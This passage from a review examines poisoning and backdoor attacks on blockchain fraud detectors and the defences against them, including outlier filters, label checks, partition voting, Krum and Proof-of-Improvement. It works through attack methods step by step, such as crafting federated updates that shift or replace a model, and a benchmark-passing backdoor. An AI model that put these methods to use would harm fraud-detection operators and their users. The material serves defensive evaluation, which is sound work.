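The team also used the 71,250 transactions from the AHEAD and ARCADE studies. When it replaced the addresses with ones the models had never seen, all three models missed every phishing and scam transaction. Their accuracy was still 80%, so ARCADE's 79% is weak evidence that a model can detect fraud. The models in this test seem to have used addresses alone, which may explain why they failed. Still, a scammer can create a new address for free, so it is odd that the paper later recommends addresses as one of the features most resistant to attack.

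As a defence, Alghuried and colleagues added altered transactions with correct labels to the training data, much as Paladini and colleagues did with imitation bank frauds. This raised the nearest-neighbour model's accuracy from 83% to 94% when transaction times were moved by a day, and the random forest's from 69% to 99% when values were raised uniformly. But the test used the same kinds of changes as the training, so the results may not hold for an attacker who makes other changes. The method also assumes that the operator's labels are correct, an assumption that label poisoning undermines.

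### Faults in how researchers test phishing detectors

In *Phishing in Wonderland* (2026), Alghuried and Mohaisen compared the datasets behind 12 phishing studies and found that seven studies had substantially changed the ratio of phishing to legitimate examples. One study had duplicated its phishing examples, increasing them from 5,448 to 38,143. When Alghuried and Mohaisen reran its method without the duplicates, F1 fell by about 18%. Copies of the same example can end up in both the training and test data, so a detector can score well by recognising examples it has already seen.

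Scores were far lower when phishing was rare. In a sample of 500,000 accounts, 729 of them phishing, a decision tree had a recall of 16% and a precision of 12%. Several studies in the review report an F1 of 0.97 on more balanced data.

High scores can also come from peculiarities of a dataset. A decision tree given only each transaction's time and block number (its block's position in the chain) had an F1 of 0.95. It had probably learned when the phishing in that dataset took place, which would not help it recognise later phishing.

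Alghuried and Mohaisen rate time as easy to manipulate and block number as resistant, because nobody can change a block number after confirmation. But nobody can change the time after confirmation either, and a scammer can change both beforehand by waiting a day to make the transaction. The two were also almost perfectly correlated in their data.

They then altered single features again. Shuffling the times cut the nearest-neighbour model's recall from 95% to 50% and the decision tree's from 100% to 95%. Altering the amounts cut recall from 99% to 32% for the nearest-neighbour model and from 99% to 60% for the decision tree. In the 2025 study, the nearest-neighbour model was the only one to withstand changed amounts, so the choice of alteration matters as much as the choice of model. The results for altered amounts are identical to those for altered contract inputs on every measure, which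 suggests a copying error.

The paper presents these attacks as evasion, but it describes shuffling times "across the dataset" without specifying whether this included the training data. If it did, the test mixed evasion with poisoning.

### Removing outliers

Many defences aimed at the training data look for unusual examples. A simple outlier filter has three steps:

1. It averages the features of all training examples in each class.
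2. It measures how far each example is from its class average.
3. It removes the most distant examples, such as the furthest 1%, before training.

Other filters use clustering or isolation forests, which measure how quickly random splits separate an example from the rest. These filters can catch crude poison, such as accounts that behave like scams but are labelled "licit". They are much less useful when poison looks ordinary. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective against clean-label attacks and stealthy backdoors.

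The most relevant test on transactions is the bank simulation by Paladini and colleagues, in which two outlier filters brought no consistent benefit.

Outlier removal can delete real fraud examples from the training set, because rare frauds are outliers too. Suppose a training set has a million transactions, 1,000 of them illicit, and a filter removes the most unusual 1% without looking at labels. If half of the illicit transactions are in that 1%, the filter deletes 500 illicit examples but less than 1% of the legitimate ones. Filtering each class separately avoids some of this loss, but it may still remove a new type of fraud that is far from the average fraud.

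Using BlockGPT's ranking to delete the three most abnormal transactions from each contract's history would have removed 42% of the attacks. This would help an anomaly detector, but a supervised detector would lose examples that are hard to replace.

Ordinary data cleaning has already removed many phishing examples from researchers' datasets. Alghuried and Mohaisen describe one study that excluded very active accounts, which cut its phishing addresses from 1,683 to 323. Another excluded accounts with fewer than four incoming transactions or less than 5 ether, which cut its phishing addresses from 3,135 to 992 and removed about 92% of its legitimate addresses. Neither filter was designed to remove poisoned data, but fixed rules like these would also be easy to exploit. A scammer could keep an account out of the training set by moving money out before the balance reaches 5 ether.

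### Comparing labels with those of similar examples

*SAGE* (2026) describes a nearest-neighbour label check called Deep k-NN. For each training example, it finds the k most similar examples. If their most common label differs from the example's own, it flags the example as poisoned. The operator can then remove the example or give it the neighbours' most common label.

This check works well against isolated false labels. For example, it flags an account labelled "licit" that has ten illicit neighbours and one licit neighbour. But an attacker can plant enough similar accounts to outnumber the real ones. In the earlier decision-tree example, the 60 planted accounts raised the number labelled "licit" to 70 out of 110. If all 110 are about equally similar, an account's 11 nearest neighbours will include about seven labelled "licit". The check would then usually pass the planted accounts and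 flag the genuine illicit ones, and removing those would complete the attack.

In the Android experiment by Lan and colleagues, mislabelled copies of TikTok also got past a neighbour filter, because their neighbours were other copies with the same wrong label. None of the Ethereum phishing studies above tested such a filter against planted labels. A genuine fraud with mostly legitimate neighbours would also fail the check, so the filter can delete rare frauds, as outlier removal can.

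Attacks that change only features can also get past it. *When AI Meets Wall Street* describes attackers who hide small changes in features such as transaction frequency and account balance but leave the labels unchanged.

Other defences compare the training data with a small set of verified examples. According to *SAGE*, many need between 100 and 1,000 examples, at least for images. De-Pois, one of these defences, uses 20% of the training data by default, and its accuracy falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrinks towards 0.5%. The verified set also has to be clean, because a single poisoned image among 100 made one detector perform worse than chance.

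A verified set is hard to build because fraud is rare. If one transaction in a thousand is illicit, a random sample of 1,000 contains one illicit example on average. The operator would have to search for confirmed frauds of each type instead, and the set would still miss new types.

### Requiring label sources to agree

An operator can also check labels by collecting tags from several sources, accepting those on which enough sources agree, and sending the rest to an analyst. If two sources must agree, an attacker would have to deceive both, and accidental errors would also be rarer. If each source wrongly tags 5% of legitimate addresses and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of legitimate addresses will be wrongly tagged by both.

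Sources often copy from one another. Chen and colleagues submitted their detector's results to Etherscan, so agreement between that detector and Etherscan's tags may be the same judgement counted twice. The operator needs to know where each tag originally came from.

Keeping only the tags that two lists share removes false tags that appear on just one, but it also leaves a detector with fewer examples. If each list independently includes half of all illicit addresses, only a quarter will be on both. Combining the lists gives the detector more examples but lets in false tags from either one. *Who Are the Phishers?* (2019) collected phishing labels from Etherscan and another reporting website and had only 1,259 addresses.

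Addresses that only one source has tagged should not automatically become "licit" examples. Treating a lack of agreement as proof that an address is licit would create false labels, and a scammer could benefit just by avoiding one of the sources. None of the labelling studies discussed here measured how many planted labels an agreement rule would stop.

### Limiting the pull of a single label

Robust losses keep every example in the training set but reduce the influence of labels to which the detector assigns low probability. If the detector gives an example's recorded label probability p, the usual loss is −ln p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. A simple robust alternative is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1.

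The difference matters because training repeatedly adjusts the detector's scores to reduce the loss. If p comes from the standard logistic function, the usual loss pulls an example's score with a strength of 1 − p, and the robust loss with a strength of p(1 − p):

| Probability given to the recorded label | Pull under −ln p | Pull under 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
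| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

If a detector gives a transaction a 99% probability of being illicit but the transaction is falsely labelled "licit", training with the usual loss shifts the detector strongly towards the false label. With the robust loss, the false label has almost no effect. However, a correct "illicit" label on a new type of fraud also has almost no effect if the detector gives the transaction a 99% probability of being legitimate. Robust losses also depend on the detector having learned the right pattern first, so they offer less protection when many false labels are consistent with each other.

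The closest test on Ethereum data was of a different noise-resistant method. *Correlating Account on Ethereum Mixing Service via Domain-Invariant feature learning* attributes StealthLink's tolerance of false pairs partly to training its feature-producing network against two other networks. The test did not isolate the effect of a robust loss.

### Voting over separate training sets

Partition voting gives a guarantee against poisoning. The randomised subsampling described earlier protects against triggers added at the time of use, whereas this method divides the training data:

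1. The operator assigns each training example to one of several partitions by a fixed rule, for instance one based on its address.
2. The operator trains a separate model on each partition.
3. Each model votes on a new transaction, and the majority decides.

A poisoned example lands in only one partition, so it can change at most one vote. The table shows the worst an attacker could do by adding examples or flipping labels when 9 of 11 models would otherwise call a transaction illicit.

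| Examples added or changed | "Illicit" votes | "Licit" votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2 | Illicit |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | Illicit |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | Licit |

The guarantee therefore covers attacks on up to three examples. In general, if the winning label has *a* votes and the other has *b*, no attack on up to (*a* − *b* − 1)/2 examples, rounded down, can change the result. This holds for any kind of poison, including clean-label attacks and backdoors, but it does not ensure that the winning label is correct.

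The rule that assigns each example must not depend on the other examples, and training on the same data must always produce the same model. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) mentions a related approach that trains models on separate datasets, compares their results and discards those that diverge.

AHEAD looks similar but lacks the guarantee. The team created artificial examples before drawing the samples, so one poisoned transaction could influence artificial examples in several groups. AHEAD also averages probabilities instead of counting votes. If four groups each give a transaction a 60% chance of being illicit and a poisoned fifth gives it 0%, the average is 48% and the transaction passes, whereas a majority vote would have flagged it by four to one.

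The guarantee holds for a limited number of changed training examples, and one transaction on a ledger can change several, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The address-poisoning transactions that Chen and colleagues counted reached 3.5 addresses each on average. One such transaction could change the features of four accounts in four partitions, which is too many for the 11 models above. If a GNN's partitions share a graph, a planted account can also affect neighbours in several partitions.

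Stronger guarantees require more partitions, which leave each model with less data. In Elliptic's usual training period, protecting against 299 poisoned examples, or 1% of the labelled transactions, would take at least 599 models, even if all the models agreed. Each would learn from about 50 transactions, only six of them illicit.

Splitting the training data harms detection of rare frauds most. If a type of fraud has 20 examples and the operator uses 100 partitions, about 82 of the models will be trained without any of them. The majority vote would then probably miss this type of fraud even if nobody had poisoned the data.

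## Does training by many parties protect a detector?

Organisations that hold different pieces of the evidence can train one detector together. A crypto exchange sees only the fraud that reaches its own customers, and privacy law may stop it from sharing the records behind its labels. Operators of smart contracts have another reason to cooperate, because attackers reuse exploits that work. *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation* (Alhaidari, Palanisamy and Krishnamurthy, 2025) reports that 9.7% of the attacks in its data exploited identical contract code on more than one blockchain.

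### How federated learning combines updates

In federated learning, many parties train one shared model and keep their data to themselves. Each round has three steps:

1. A coordinator sends every party the current model.
2. Each party trains the model further on its own data and returns the change in the model's weights, called an update.
3. The coordinator averages the updates and adds the average to the shared model.

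The coordinator never sees the training data, so it cannot remove suspect examples. A malicious party can train on false labels, or skip the training and send whatever numbers it likes.

Suppose five exchanges each send an update for a single weight, which raises an account's score when the account forwards money quickly. Four of the exchanges are honest and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4.

| Fifth exchange | Its update | Average of all five | Median of all five |
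|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Malicious | −9.4 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

The malicious exchange wanted an average of −1, so it used the other four updates to calculate the one it needed to send. This hardly changed the median. The median would fail as a defence if three of the five exchanges were malicious, because the middle value would then be one of theirs.

Attackers do not usually know the other parties' updates, but late in training they can assume that they are close to zero. García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025) explain in *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)* how one party can then replace the whole model. If G is the current model, A is the model the attacker wants, and n parties take part, the attacker sends n(A − G). Averaging divides this by n, so the new model is about G + (A − G) = A.

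### Krum

Krum is a rule for choosing one whole update instead of averaging them all. It treats each update as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and selects the point closest to its neighbours. The coordinator first sets f, the number of malicious parties it expects. It then gives each update Vᵢ the score

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to Vᵢ. The lowest score wins.

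With five exchanges and f = 1, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The update of 1.0 scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, the update of 1.4 scores 0.25, and the malicious one scores about 214. Krum applies the update of 1.0, which has the lowest score, and discards the rest.

Discarding outlying updates loses useful information when the parties have different data. If only one exchange has seen a new scam, its honest update may be far from the others and be discarded. García-Márquez and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to tell an attacker from an honest party with unusual data.

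### A detector that anyone can train

A coordinator can also judge each update by testing the new model on a benchmark. Alhaidari and colleagues built such a system for decentralised finance (DeFi), financial services that run as smart contracts. They collected 298 attacks, comprising 402 transactions, on eight blockchains from 2020 to April 2025. Losses totalled $3.74 billion. They trained their models on the earlier 202 attacks and tested them on the later 96, with normal transactions added to both sets.

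The models use seven features that a contract can read while a transaction is running: the time, the blockchain, the function called, the sender's limit on computation, and code numbers for three addresses (the original sender, the immediate sender and the receiver).

Running a model on Ethereum is expensive, so training is done on a layer-2 network, a cheaper blockchain that bundles its transactions and records them on Ethereum. The layer-2 network sends Ethereum a short fingerprint of the new weights, then the weights, and a contract on Ethereum rejects any weights that do not match the fingerprint. This check stops weights altered in transit from being accepted, but it does not catch a model poisoned during training, because the fingerprint is made from the poisoned weights.

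Wallets can get a score for free. A DeFi contract can also run the model inside the transaction being scored and reject the transaction if the score is bad. This works even when a thief has skipped the public queue. At May 2025 prices, this check cost $0.17 per transaction with a linear model and up to $3.42 with the most expensive neural network.

The table shows results on the later attacks. CNN stands for convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across its inputs.

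| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 18.6% | 0.774 |
| Support vector machine | 95.8% | 13.8% | 0.800 |
| CNN, ten filters of width 4 | 97.9% | 15.4% | 0.795 |
| CNN, four filters of width 4 | 92.7% | 10.4% | 0.820 |
| CNN, four filters of width 5 | 12.5% | 0.3% | 0.221 |

The paper's abstract reports over 97% detection and an F1 of 0.82, but these figures come from different models. The model with the best F1 would reject one legitimate transaction in ten. On the invented chain with 1,000 illicit transactions in a million, it would raise over 100,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct.

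### Proof-of-Improvement

The system decides which updates to accept by a rule called Proof-of-Improvement:

1. A contributor submits a training example and deposits tokens as a stake.
2. A contract updates the model and tests it on a public benchmark of past attacks and normal transactions.
3. The contract accepts the update if accuracy, precision, recall or F1 rises and none of the four falls.
4. If the contract accepts the update, the contributor gets the stake back plus a reward that grows with the improvement. Otherwise, the contributor loses the stake, which helps pay for other people's rewards.

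Contributors who have staked tokens can also vote to change the benchmark, or to undo an accepted update within a fixed period, such as a week.

The rule can punish honest contributors. A correct example of a new type of attack may not improve any score if the benchmark contains nothing like it. The contract would then reject the example and keep the stake, so the detector could not learn about the new attack until participants voted to add it to the benchmark.

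Alhaidari and colleagues tested the rule by starting models on 50 real examples and then adding malicious examples, with flipped labels or noisy features, equal to half the training data. The linear models became much worse without the rule, and performance was more stable with it. But the team measured performance on the same test data that the rule used to decide which updates to accept. Since the rule rejects any update that lowers the score on those data, the scores could not fall. A separate test set would have shown whether the detector still worked on other data.

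### Getting a backdoor past the benchmark

Proof-of-Improvement should stop crude poisoning that lowers benchmark scores, but a backdoor need not lower them. Suppose a benchmark has 100 attacks and 400 legitimate transactions. The attacker proposes an update that corrects one false alarm and also teaches the model to mark any transaction with a certain trigger as legitimate.

| | Before the update | After the update |
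|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attacks caught | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 40 | 39 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| Precision | 69.2% | 69.8% |
| Recall | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| F1 | 0.783 | 0.786 |
| Attacks caught when they carry the trigger | 90% | 0% |

Three scores rise and none falls, so the contract accepts the update and pays the attacker a reward.

The difficulty of building such an update depends on what contributors may submit. In the paper's main text, they submit single training examples, so an attacker would have to plant the backdoor in small steps that each pass the test. In the appendix's pseudocode, a contributor can propose a complete set of new weights, so the attacker could prepare the whole backdoor in advance. A linear model with seven inputs probably has little capacity to encode a hidden rule, but a neural network has more.

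The public benchmark also weakens the penalty. An attacker can download it, test thousands of candidate updates privately, and stake tokens only on one that passes. The vote to undo updates helps only if somebody notices the backdoor before the period ends, and the attacker can wait until afterward to use the trigger. Alhaidari and colleagues leave detecting hidden backdoors to future work.

### What happened in tests on images

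Three recent studies tested blockchain-based defences for federated learning, all on images instead of fraud data. García-Márquez and colleagues' 2025 study is the most useful here because it compares Krum with selecting models by benchmark accuracy. It builds on an existing design, Proof of Federated Learning, which divides the parties into pools. Each pool trains its own model, and the model with the highest accuracy on a shared set of images goes onto the blockchain. The study's version, Krum Federated Chain, adds Krum inside each pool.

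The networks had 200 parties in three pools, or 100 parties in two pools for the photographs. In the harder test, one malicious party in every pool scaled up its update each round to plant a backdoor. The trigger was a small square or cross. The table shows how often images with the trigger received the attacker's label. With ten classes, a model without a backdoor would assign that label about 10% of the time.

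| Method | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central server, averaging | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Ordinary blockchain, averaging | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Most accurate pool wins | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Krum alone | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Krum Federated Chain | 10% | 8% | 10% |

Training on an ordinary blockchain did not help. Choosing the most accurate pool worked when only one pool was under attack but failed when no pool was clean. Krum stopped the backdoor with or without the blockchain, so the protection came mostly from Krum.

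On the photographs, the ordinary blockchain's model was 94.3% accurate despite its backdoor, while Krum's clean model was 88.3% accurate. A rule that chose the more accurate model would have chosen the one with the backdoor. This does not directly test Proof-of-Improvement, which compares each update with the previous model, but it shows that a model with a working backdoor can still score well on a benchmark.

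*Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, extends the design by letting operators choose how each pool combines its updates and which score decides the winner. The tests added a task in which the model sorted photographs of celebrities by whether the person was smiling. Each round involved 75 of the 200 parties.

When attackers flipped labels in every pool, the version with Krum kept 84% accuracy on the ten-class photographs. Accuracy fell to 10% with averaging, no better than guessing, and to 16% when choosing the best pool without Krum. But Krum also lowered accuracy when nobody attacked, reaching 84% on the same photographs compared with 97% for averaging.

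The backdoor results are harder to interpret. Even with only one pool under attack, the version with Krum scored between 59% and 78% on the attacker's task. The paper counts this as a successful defence because the model's loss on that task was high, and suggests that the model gave the attacker's label with low confidence. Low confidence can't explain the losses, which reached 17 on the handwritten digits. When a model picks one of ten labels, that label has a probability of at least 10%, so the loss for it is at most −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. The high average must come from images that the model confidently gave some other label. The 2025 study found rates near 10% for the same kind of defence, so the two studies may have measured the attacker's task differently. If they didn't, much of the backdoor survived Krum.

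In *FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025), each party uses a clean public dataset to train a "judge", an isolation forest that learns how a model's weights normally change during training. The parties vote for the best judge, use it to check every update, and average only the updates that more than half of them accept.

The team tested this on photographs of cats and dogs with 50, 100 and 150 parties. Malicious parties changed the labels on 35% of their images from dog to cat. The shared model's accuracy stayed above 98% with up to 35% of the parties malicious. At that share, only about 12% of all labels were false, and the model had learned from other images before the experiment began. The team ran no comparison without the judge, so it is unclear how much the judge contributed.

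The judge also rejected many honest updates. With a quarter of the parties malicious, it usually caught 95% to 100% of the bad updates in later rounds, but its F1 was mostly 0.70 to 0.75, which implies that roughly four in ten rejected updates were honest. In fraud detection, those might include updates from parties that had seen new patterns. The clean public dataset would also be hard to assemble, since verified fraud examples are scarce.

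The classes in all these image tests were far more balanced than those in ledger data. Federated training did not stop the backdoor in the experiment on Bitcoin transaction graphs described earlier.

### What an honest majority can guarantee

Qu, Ma and colleagues (2023) go further in *Towards Blockchain-Assisted Privacy-Aware Data Sharing For Edge Intelligence*, claiming that agreement among enough nodes removes poisoning altogether. They simulated a network in which doctors and patients share health data. An attacker poisoned 20% of the data. Once a community had more than 30 users, the error fell to zero, and they describe the attack as "totally mitigated".

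The claimed protection is that an attacker needs more than half the nodes to approve a change, which assumes that honest members can recognise false data. A doctor may be able to check a colleague's entry against a patient's file, but an exchange usually can't check whether a stranger's address belongs to a scammer. Qu and colleagues also calculated that the computing power needed to take over the chain grows exponentially with its length, but a poisoner doesn't need to rewrite old records.

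The accuracy of a majority vote depends on what the voters know. Suppose 31 honest members independently vote on whether a label is false. If each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 99% of the time. If a well-disguised scam lowers each member's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 13% of the time, and adding more members makes it worse. If all 31 base their votes on the same Etherscan tag, the majority is no more likely to be right than a single member.

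An honest majority guarantees that everyone ends up with the same record and that a minority cannot force through an update the others reject. It also limits how far a minority can move the model when updates are combined with a rule such as the median, but none of these protections ensures that the labels are correct.

On an open network, one person can create many accounts, so a majority of accounts may belong to a single attacker. Counting staked tokens instead of accounts avoids this but lets a rich attacker buy control. Alhaidari and colleagues warn that someone could collect enough tokens to change their benchmark or undo good updates. They suggest checking participants' identities or making each extra vote cost more than the last.
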